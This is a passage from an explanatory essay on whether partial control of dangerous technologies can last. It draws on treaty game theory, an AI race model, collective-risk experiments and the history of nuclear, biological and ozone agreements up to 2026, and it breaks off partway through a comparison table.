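All these models need an estimate of the risk, and the available estimates differ widely. Thorstad cites a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100, from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk. The astronomer Martin Rees gave a 50% chance of civilizational collapse over the same period. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on short-range questions) put it at 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters.

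The tournament's extinction figures correspond to constant hazard rates of about 0.08% a year for the experts and 0.013% for the superforecasters. If those rates continued for a thousand years, the chance of survival would be about 45% and 88% respectively, so a sixfold disagreement about this century makes a large difference in the long run. A good record on questions that resolve within a year or two is limited evidence of skill at forecasting 2100.

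Better estimates of the risk this century would not settle whether partial control can last, because a 6% risk by 2100 is compatible both with a hazard that soon falls toward zero and with one that rises for another two centuries. Forecasters would also need to estimate the risk in later centuries, assuming humanity survives that long, and how much of any decline they expect to come from stronger collective control.

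## Game theory and laboratory experiments on incomplete agreements

How much stronger collective control can become depends partly on whether states and firms will join and keep to agreements that would benefit them all. Game theorists study this with models in which each player does what is best for itself, given what the others do. The players are in a *Nash equilibrium* if none of them could gain by changing only its own choice, and they can stay there indefinitely even if the outcome is terrible for all of them.

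### Treaties that nobody can enforce

No world authority forces countries to join a treaty, and members can usually withdraw. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) therefore studies treaties that have to hold without outside enforcement. Such a treaty is usually considered stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining.

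An invented example shows how demanding this test is. Ten identical countries each decide how far to cut a shared danger. Each unit cut is worth 1 to every country, and cutting $q$ units costs a country $q^2/2$. A country acting alone cuts one unit, because any further cut would cost it more than it gets back. If $k$ countries sign a treaty to maximize their combined net benefit, each member cuts $k$ units, while outsiders still cut one.

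| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – |

In a game with ten countries, all would be far better off in a full treaty than with none, but any one of them could then raise its payoff from 50 to 81.5 by leaving. Countries keep leaving until three members remain. Each of the three gets 11.5 and would get the same if it left the other two in the treaty, so it has no reason to leave. The treaty of three achieves about 12% of the possible gain from cooperation. With a hundred countries, the stable treaty still has three members but yields only about 0.1% of the possible gain.

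The treaty could keep more members by requiring less of them. Suppose it requires 3.5 units from each of the ten countries instead of 10, and whenever a member leaves, the others cut back in proportion to the fall in membership. Staying is then worth slightly more than leaving, and the ten countries get nearly half of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, however, such a treaty could require only about 3.7 units from each instead of 100, and would deliver about 5% of the possible gain. Many signatories may therefore be a sign that a treaty requires little.

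Barrett also modelled a treaty as a game that countries play repeatedly, so members can punish a cheat later. The threat is credible only if they would carry it out rather than forgive the cheat and renegotiate. In both of his models, when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on what those countries would do anyway.

This result counts against the claim that partial control must be temporary. The treaty of three neither collapses nor grows, so it is institutionally stable, although it leaves nearly all of the danger in place. The result also depends heavily on how many countries could build the dangerous technology. If only three could, the stable treaty would include all of them, which is a reason to negotiate before the technology spreads.

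Penalties can deter countries from leaving a treaty. In the ten-country case, a country would gain 31.5 by leaving the full treaty, so a trade restriction that reduced its payoff by more than that would keep it in. The ozone treaty used trade restrictions in this way. But Barrett warns in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that trade restrictions powerful enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. He recommends separate but linked climate agreements, each covering a particular gas. A similar approach to technology would mean strict agreements on a few dangerous activities instead of one treaty on innovation.

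### When one mistaken actor is enough

Free-riding isn't the only way an incomplete agreement can fail. Suppose ten laboratories each have to judge whether to publish a discovery that would in fact do more harm than good. All of them want what is best for the world, and each has an independent 5% chance of misjudging the matter and publishing. The chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

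Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the *unilateralist's curse*, which arises when any one of several actors can take a step that affects them all. The formula is the same as for Bostrom's would-be attackers, but here nobody means any harm. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the more actors there are, the more that actor is likely to overestimate the value of acting. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

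Honest actors can partly correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to each other. Each should consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and so demand better evidence before going ahead. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an initiative's true value and the errors in judging it both have a standard deviation of 1. With two actors, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the value exceeds 0.54, and with four the threshold rises to 1. Actors therefore need to know roughly how many others are in the same position, which is hard when the others are working in secret.

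An incomplete agreement can do much better here than in Barrett's model. If nine of the ten laboratories agree to follow a majority vote among themselves, the risk falls from 40% to about 5%, and nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the laboratory outside the agreement. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because a laboratory that refuses to join is likely to be unusually confident in its own judgement.

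The same arithmetic is a problem for agreements that need everyone's consent. If ten countries must all ratify a good treaty and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 40% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues cite the United Nations Security Council veto as a real example, although some vetoes reflect national interests rather than mistakes. Requiring unanimity to restrict a technology could therefore make a world too slow to stop bad projects, while requiring it to allow a technology would block many good ones.

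Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which actors in this position become less willing to act alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. This is a good objection to general deference to the majority, but it has less force where one wrong decision could be irreversible. The 40% figure depends on the laboratories making mistakes independently. If all ten relied on the same flawed study, they would tend to be wrong together, and the risk would be closer to 5%.

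### How a race affects safety

Actors with less generous motives may knowingly take a risk because they fear that a rival will win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

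A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. With $e=1$, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. If $n$ teams know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own, the chance of disaster in equilibrium is

$$1-\frac{\mu}{en}$$

as long as $\mu$ is less than $en$, and zero otherwise. More teams and more enmity raise the risk. A higher $\mu$ lowers it, because precautions then matter less to the outcome of the race and teams gain less by skimping on them.

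The table uses Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with $\mu=2$, which means ability can add up to twice as much to a team's score as abandoning every precaution.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows every ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, $e=1$ | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, $e=1$ | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, $e=0.5$ | 0% | 19% | 23% |
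| 5 teams, $e=0.5$ | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information is dangerous in this model because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. If every team knows every team's ability, the leader takes fewer precautions the closer its nearest rival is, because being careful could let that rival win.

Adding teams can make the race safer. When each team knows only its own ability, the weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. With $\mu=5$ and $e=0.5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Armstrong and colleagues still think that encouraging teams to merge is usually the most helpful way to change the number of teams.

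The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to race. Outside the model, rivals also need information to check that others are keeping a promise, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. The model therefore does not imply that governments should keep rivals ignorant of one another. Inspections could do harm if there is no agreement behind them, but they could also make an enforceable agreement possible.

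The model also assumes that the first team to finish wins everything and that safety always slows a team down. If customers reject unsafe systems, or if safety research also makes a system more useful, teams have less reason to skimp on safety. The percentages apply only to the model, but the effect of enmity is probably more general, because a team that would be nearly as content to see its rival succeed has little reason to risk everyone's safety.

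### Games that may never settle

All of these models assume that players find an equilibrium. Kusnezov and Jones (2017), in *Are Some Technologies Beyond Regulatory Regimes?*, doubt that players will find one when cheap technology gives many people many options. Kusnezov worked at the US National Nuclear Security Administration and Jones at Sandia National Laboratories. They describe successful treaty negotiations as the discovery of an equilibrium that already exists. Negotiators could find one during the Cold War because there were few nuclear powers. Kusnezov and Jones suggest that cyber security and gene editing may have no equilibrium.

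They use a model in which players learn from experience. Each player scores its options by how well they would have done in the past, then favours the options with higher scores. The *memory loss rate* $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how quickly players forget. The *intensity of choice* $\beta$ measures how strongly they favour what has worked. With $p$ players and many options, behaviour settles down only if, roughly,

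$$\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\gtrsim\sqrt{p}.$$

With a hundred players, stability would require $\alpha$ to be at least ten times $\beta$. Kusnezov and Jones think hackers remember what worked and repeat it, which means a low $\alpha$ and a high $\beta$. On this view, regulators could produce stability only by making people choose almost at random, for example through coercion so heavy that every option looked equally bad.

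*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extends *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (2011), a study of two-player games, to games with more players. Sanders, Galla and Farmer generated payoffs at random, held them fixed and let the players learn. In one three-player game, the probability that a player would use a particular action varied over time by a factor of up to $10^{20}$. As the number of players grows toward infinity, the range of conditions under which all players reliably settle on a single stable pattern shrinks to zero.

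This does not support Kusnezov and Jones's stronger claim that such games have no Nash equilibria. Any game with finitely many players and options has at least one if players may choose at random between options, and Sanders and colleagues note that complicated games typically have many. The difficulty is finding them. This makes Kusnezov and Jones's conclusion less bleak, because a treaty, a law or a widely known custom can direct people to an equilibrium they would not have reached by trial and error.

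The players in the model also never communicate, and they care only about their own payoffs. Chaos appears mainly when one player's gain tends to be another's loss. When interests are aligned and memories are long, players usually settle on one of several stable patterns. Attackers and defenders in cyber security plausibly fit the competitive case. States that would all suffer from an engineered pandemic have more closely aligned interests, even if they are rivals in other ways. Irregular behaviour also doesn't have to be catastrophic. Burglars and locksmiths have been adapting to each other for centuries without reaching a final equilibrium, and most homes are reasonably secure.

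### When technology changes the payoffs

Sanders and colleagues held the payoffs fixed, but new technology can change them, and this may be a more serious problem for cooperation. Cooperation often depends on repetition. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both cheat. Say that cooperation pays 3 to each, mutual cheating pays 1 to each, and a player who cheats a cooperator gets 5. If the game continues after each round with probability $w$, and one betrayal ends cooperation for good, cooperating is worthwhile when

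$$\frac{3}{1-w}\ge 5+\frac{w}{1-w},$$

which requires $w$ to be at least 50%. Two countries with a 90% chance of another round would therefore keep their agreement.

Suppose a new weapon raises the reward for successful cheating from 5 to 12. Cooperation then requires an 82% chance of another round, and the actual chance is 90%, so the agreement still holds. Suppose also that technology moves so fast that each round carries a 10% chance of making the old agreement irrelevant. The chance of another round that matters then falls to 81%, and the agreement breaks, although it would have survived either change alone.

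Players in the example know the payoffs, but with an unfamiliar technology they may not know what a rival could gain by cheating, or whether the old agreement still covers the activity that matters. Promises and reputations are then worth less, because nobody can tell how long the conditions that made them valuable will last. This supports the claim about speed separately from the slowness of negotiation, because even an agreement already in force could fail.

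The argument assumes that important payoffs change often, unpredictably and faster than the parties can amend their agreement. Most inventions do not alter the payoffs between great powers. A large change can also favour cooperation, as when weapons that could survive a surprise attack made striking first less tempting. The parties can also change the game by adding inspections or penalties. Rapid progress in one well-understood direction is therefore less worrying than several unfamiliar capabilities arriving at once.

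### Playing against a shared disaster

Laboratory experiments can test whether people behave as these models assume. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. Otherwise they lost it with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

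A player who paid an equal share of €20 kept €20 if the group reached the target. In a group that paid nothing, a player could expect to keep €4 on average at a 90% risk, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. Reaching the target was clearly worthwhile only at the 90% risk, and even then only about half of the groups succeeded. Groups generally failed at the lower risks.

Failure at 10% was reasonable, because paying nothing was the better bet. But a civilization that kept taking such bets would have poor long-term prospects, even if each one looked sensible.

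Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into forty groups of ten, with ten groups for each of four treatments. Each player had €11 to spend on contributions and another €20 to cover possible losses. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each player in the group. If the group fell short of a threshold, each player lost money. Before buying chips, players communicated by proposing a group target and pledging their own contributions, but neither the proposals nor the pledges were binding.

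When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss €15, eight of the ten groups avoided catastrophe. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, every group failed, whether or not the loss was certain. The groups that knew the threshold contributed just over 150 chips on average, and the others fewer than 80.

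Players also kept their pledges more often when they knew the threshold. In that case, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, and each of the two failures resulted from one player breaking a pledge. Most players who did not know the threshold contributed less than they had pledged, even though they had proposed higher targets for the group.

Incentives explain most of this. If the threshold is 150 and the others have provided 135, a player who withholds the last 15 chips makes everyone, including himself, lose €15. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and with the €0.05 that every chip pays, his total benefit is €0.20. An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player does not buy it, although it would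 be worth €2 to the group.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) summarizes a 2014 follow-up experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg that used narrower ranges. Each treatment again had ten groups of ten players. The middle column of the table shows how much one more chip within the uncertain range is worth to the player who buys it, calculated in the same way.

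| Threshold, in chips | Value to the buyer of one more €1 chip | Groups that avoided catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 |

No group succeeded until the extra chip was worth more than its price. This behaviour closely matches the theory, but the result is discouraging for technology because nobody knows which experiment, weapon or AI system would lead to disaster, let alone where the threshold lies to within a few percent. Fear of an unknown threshold is therefore unlikely to hold an agreement together by itself. Negotiators can sometimes draw a clear line where no natural one exists, as the test ban did by prohibiting every nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. But crossing such a line does not automatically cause a catastrophe,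 so the agreement needs some other penalty to deter violations.

### Warnings, talk and representatives

Better science might reveal the threshold as people get closer to it. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in Australia with forty groups of six. Each player had $40, played ten rounds and stood to lose 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. In one treatment the threshold was $120. In the other three it could be anything from $0 to $240, but players in two of these received an unexpected warning in the sixth round. A vague warning narrowed the range to $84–156, and a precise one to $108–132.

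Unlike the vague warning, the precise one increased cooperation and lowered the risk of catastrophe, though not reliably. Hurlstone and colleagues had suspected that early uncertainty might let contributions fall too far for a group to recover. Their results modestly support the worry about response lags, since even an accurate warning can come when half the time to act has passed.

Communication helps more when everybody knows the target. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier game with a certain threshold in which a computer made three poor players pay the maximum for three rounds while three rich players paid nothing. When the players then chose for themselves, the rich still paid much less. When players could make non-binding pledges in the fourth and seventh rounds, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor trusted them, and far more groups reached the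 threshold. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2018) repeated Milinski's 90% treatment and compared it with groups whose members started with between €20 and €60. The unequal groups shared the effort unfairly.

In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* (2020), players could tell each other how they felt about the game and how they expected it to go. This improved results even in culturally mixed groups. It did not change the behavior of the real free riders, but it helped cooperative players keep contributing when the group had fallen behind. An agreement might therefore survive some cheating if enough members are willing to cover the shortfall, but it would not survive if one cheat could cause the catastrophe alone.

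States negotiate through representatives, which most of these games leave out. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes groups of 18 people, divided into six "countries" of three, who played three games of ten rounds each. In the published experiment, *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (2016), players could re-elect or vote out their representative after each game. They chose representatives who contributed less and left the others to make up the difference. This pressure can produce enough total effort, but only if others give way, so two equally stubborn representatives could easily both fail.

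Anna Dreber, then at Harvard, told the news agency IPS that the groups that failed in Milinski's first game could learn to do better by playing again. This is surely right in the laboratory, and Barrett and Dannenberg gave their students five practice rounds. But people might not get a second attempt after a real catastrophe.

### From students to states

We can't infer from these experiments how often states or firms would cooperate. The players were mostly students, and they played anonymously for a few euros, which cannot reproduce the fear of a nuclear war or the profits from a new technology. They also had no voters, shareholders or spies. The success rates are uncertain too, because each treatment had only ten groups. No successes in ten is compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, and four in ten with anything from 12% to 74%.

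Laboratory experiments are much better evidence about causes than comparisons of treaties, because a historian can never hold as much constant. Barrett and Dannenberg kept the players, the average threshold and the average loss the same, changed what the players knew, and saw cooperation collapse. Hurlstone and colleagues found the same pattern in a longer game in another country. States usually calculate their interests more carefully than students do, so it is reasonable to expect them to respond to the same change in incentives. But states can also do things that the players could not, such as imposing sanctions or refusing to trade.

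The games are a poorer guide to a race between firms or great powers. No player in them gains from another's loss, so they correspond to an enmity of zero in Armstrong and colleagues' model. A firm that slows down may lose customers to a competitor, and a state may fear that a rival will use its lead to dominate it. Cooperation is presumably harder under those conditions than among students who have nothing against one another.

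In both theory and experiments, people keep a voluntary agreement when each of them can see that breaking it would hurt them personally, and promises do little otherwise. But players in experiments can be less selfish than theory predicts. Barrett and Dannenberg's theory predicted that players facing an uncertain threshold would contribute nothing, yet they contributed about half of the 150 chips that groups with a known threshold needed. Making half the needed effort against a gradual harm such as ordinary pollution still brings a real benefit, but in this game it left nearly every group below 100 chips, where catastrophe was certain.

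## The record of partial control since 1945

Forecasts that partial control cannot last are now eighty years old, which is long enough to check some of them. Physicists who had worked on the atomic bomb, including Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer, contributed to *One World or None* (Masters and Way 1946), as did Albert Einstein. The book was the first formal publication of the Federation of American Scientists, which Manhattan Project veterans had started. It sold a hundred thousand copies at a dollar each, according to the federation's *Revisiting One World or None* (2007).

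Time's *World War III Preview* (1946) summarized the book for a wide audience. None of the contributors believed in an effective defence against atomic bombs delivered by aircraft or rocket. Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe thought almost any industrial nation could start making bombs in about five years without stealing any secrets. Edward Condon, who worried about sabotage, wrote that an attacker could keep the equivalent of twenty thousand tons of TNT under the counter of a candy store, and that the United States would need a tighter police state than any in history to guard against it.

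Many Manhattan Project scientists concluded that only a world government could keep people safe. Inkstick's *Manhattan Project scientists believed the way we get out alive is world government* describes four of them at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who wrote to 154 mostly American and British public figures for advice on establishing one. More than a hundred replied. The four wanted every nation to soon hand over its power to declare war and keep armies.

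The philosopher Bertrand Russell opened his 1950 essay *The Future of Mankind* by predicting that one of three things would happen before the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". Human life would end, the world would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population, or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war would unite the world. The Spectator (1947) had already reported his view that international inspection might stop countries from making atomic weapons in peacetime, but that only a world government could stop them during a war. According to Perkins (1994), in the first years after 1945 Russell hoped that the United States, while it alone had the bomb, would threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept world government or international control of atomic energy.

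None of Russell's three outcomes had come about by the end of the century. His forecast is hard to refute outright because it allowed for an unforeseeable event, and the Federation of American Scientists offers a candidate for that event. *One World or None* had described a future of several wary nuclear powers in shifting alliances, as before 1914. It did not foresee a world of two blocs, in which deterrence seems to have been much more reliable than its contributors expected. In 2007 the federation called the book's title "quaintly anachronistic", though it thought the world was becoming more like the one the scientists had feared.

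The scientists were better at predicting whether countries could build a bomb than whether they would choose to. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, four years after the Americans, and Bostrom notes that without its spies it would have needed only another year or two. Many other industrial countries could have built one too, but most never tried.

How badly Russell's forecast failed depends on how sure he was. If he was 95% confident and put no weight on world government, his forecast implies a hazard rate of about 6% a year, which would make the chance of getting from 1950 to 2026 roughly 1%. So the record is strong evidence against a danger as urgent as the one he described. It is much weaker evidence against the view that one of the same three endings will come within five hundred years.

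### Atomic weapons without an atomic authority

The scientists did get an official proposal for nearly full control over one technology. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, endorsed a plan from a panel chaired by David Lilienthal. Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would have held a worldwide monopoly in most major areas of atomic energy. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that the authority would have depended less on inspecting other people's plants than on owning the facilities, materials and processes that a bomb requires.

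Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents, took the plan to the United Nations that June and added a demand that violators face immediate punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban the bomb first and discuss how to verify compliance afterward. Neither side would give way on whether the Americans should give up their bombs before or after controls were in place.

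The UN Atomic Energy Commission approved Baruch's approach by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, according to a newspaper report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. When the majority plan reached the Security Council in June 1948, nine members voted for it and two against. The Soviet vote was a veto, according to State Department records.

Better diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which discusses documents from Stalin's files, reports that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. One of his delegation's scientific advisers had complained that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. Meanwhile, Stalin continued the crash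 bomb programme he had launched in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and had understood that Truman would not give up his.

The failure to agree on international control of atomic energy in 1946 is some evidence against the view that danger drives states to accept a common authority. Later negotiators have rarely had such a simple problem. In 1946 the destruction of Hiroshima was a recent memory, the United States had a monopoly it could offer to trade, and only two governments were essential to a bargain.

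Without an authority, it was natural to expect the bomb to spread. In *The President's News Conference*, Kennedy (1963) said he was "haunted by the feeling" that, "unless we are successful", there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. There are nine today, but that doesn't make his prediction wrong, because it was conditional. He was arguing for a test ban, and he got a partial one that summer.

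The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. Nearly every country has joined, but that alone doesn't show that the treaty restrained them, since a country that doesn't want a bomb gives up nothing by signing. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) and still found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Nobody can fully observe what governments wanted before they signed, so the direction of this effect is more believable than its exact size.

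Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa, by contrast, dismantled the six bombs it had built, then joined in 1991. The treaty seems to have restrained countries that were undecided, but not those that felt they needed a bomb badly enough to accept the sacrifices.

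Deterrence also helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could all have built bombs, but American promises to defend them gave them less reason to. When South Korea started a programme in the 1970s, American pressure, including threats to the alliance, helped to stop it. But Pakistan and North Korea concluded that they needed their own weapons to deter attack. The difficulty of making fissile material also helped limit proliferation everywhere. Because these causes operated together for decades, historians cannot say precisely how much each contributed.

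### After New START

From 1972, Washington and Moscow limited their own strategic weapons through a series of agreements, the last of which, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The treaty had been weakening for years, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) recounts. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023.

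Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called the idea good but gave no formal reply, according to Fakti.bg (2026), which relays Reuters. The United States wants a treaty that includes China, whose arsenal has grown from about 200 warheads to more than 600 since 2020, but China has refused. American officials met separately with Russian and Chinese officials in Geneva in February. Six months after the old treaty expired, however, a source told Kommersant (2026), a Russian newspaper, that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on the subject.

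By October the Kremlin was calling the situation extremely dangerous, and Trump said he was ready to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping, the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô (2026) reported. On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said a new treaty covering all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (2026). A treaty among nine countries would be much harder to negotiate than one between two, for the reasons in Barrett's model.

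*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles, about 130 more than a year earlier. A summary of *World nuclear forces* (2026) by SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that publishes the estimates, adds that 2,100 to 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles. These figures date from just before the treaty lapsed, so they cannot show the effect of losing its limits.

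This history fits neither side of the argument very well. Control over nuclear weapons grew for decades without any world authority, which supports the defenders of partial control. It then weakened without a catastrophe, a halt or any move toward fuller control. The four-step argument can account for that outcome only as a stage on the way to one of its endings.

### Biology

On paper, states gave up biological weapons more completely than nuclear ones. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons, but it has no inspectors. Negotiators spent years on a protocol that would have added them, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

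The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention and then broke it on an enormous scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. The government blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected the truth, but this was hard to prove because nobody could inspect the site. The scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme, and President Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

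For almost twenty years, the Biological Weapons Convention coexisted with the largest biological weapons programme in history, despite its very wide membership. Anyone who judged the convention only by whether it remained in force would have called it stable. It probably had most of its effect on countries that saw little use for weapons that are hard to aim and may infect the side that uses them.

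Scientists have also tried to control biology through professional norms. In December 2015, a few months after a Chinese team reported the first editing of human embryos, an international summit in Washington agreed that it would be irresponsible to create a child from an edited embryo until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad social agreement to proceed. Three years later the researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. He had altered a gene called CCR5 to try to make the girls resistant to HIV. Other scientists condemned him almost unanimously. By the time a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019, a third edited child had been born.

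The case illustrates the unilateralist's curse. Thousands of laboratories had the equipment and nearly all of them held back, but one went ahead. The norm survived. No clinic began to offer the procedure, and China made it a specific criminal offence in 2021. The harm was also limited, since the breach harmed or endangered three children and could not spread from person to person. A norm that 99% of laboratories obey works well against a danger like this but would be nearly useless against a pathogen that needed only one release. The norm may be harder to maintain once the technique is safe enough to sell. In 2025 Preventive, an American company, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could be made safe.

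Mirror life is the most encouraging case in biology because the warning came before anyone could make a mirror organism. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by molecular shape, as do many of the viruses and other predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants while very little attacked it.

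In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists described this danger in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in the journal *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought such an organism was at least ten years away and recommended that nobody try to build one unless strong evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working toward one, and Adamala stopped. During 2025 scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where the limits should lie, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror microbes. At the end of that year there was still no binding treaty, and restraint depended on persuasion and funders' decisions.

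The proposed restriction rules out little useful research so far. Chemists can go on making individual mirror molecules, some of which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Deciding whether to restrict intermediate steps will be harder. A working mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would be useful for making those drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Scientists disagree about whether to stop before building one, and the decision matters more as other groups learn the techniques.

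### The ozone layer

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. It first required countries only to halve their production and consumption of the main gases, but later amendments required them to phase the gases out. Every country has now joined, and production of the controlled substances has fallen by about 99%. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition around 2066.

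The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the gases it controlled, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. Once substitutes looked feasible, the large producers had less to fear from a ban and could hope to sell the replacements. The protocol also barred members from trading in the gases with countries outside it, which removed much of the advantage of staying out, and a fund paid poorer countries for the cost of switching. The US government and the large producers would presumably have been far less cooperative if the ban had threatened refrigeration itself.

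Cheating did occur. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers were using CFC-11. After the publicity and a Chinese crackdown, emissions fell again within a year or two. Monitoring stations around the world can detect such violations because the gas spreads through the atmosphere, whereas Biopreparat could hide its work inside factories.

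Luck also played a part. In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that industry might have developed similar compounds with bromine instead of chlorine, which is nearly a hundred times less destructive to ozone, atom for atom. The world would then have had a severe ozone hole everywhere and in every season, probably in the 1970s, before anyone understood the chemistry. A lag of thirteen years was short enough because chlorine happens to destroy ozone more slowly than bromine does.

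### Why some controls worked better

| Case | Who had to hold back | Ease of checking | Cost of restraint | Response lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | A few dozen capable states | Fairly good, with failures such as Iraq | High for states with dangerous enemies | 25 years, from the first bomb to the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Superpower arsenals | Two states at first, now at least three | Good with satellites and inspections | Moderate | 27 years, from the first bomb to the first limits |
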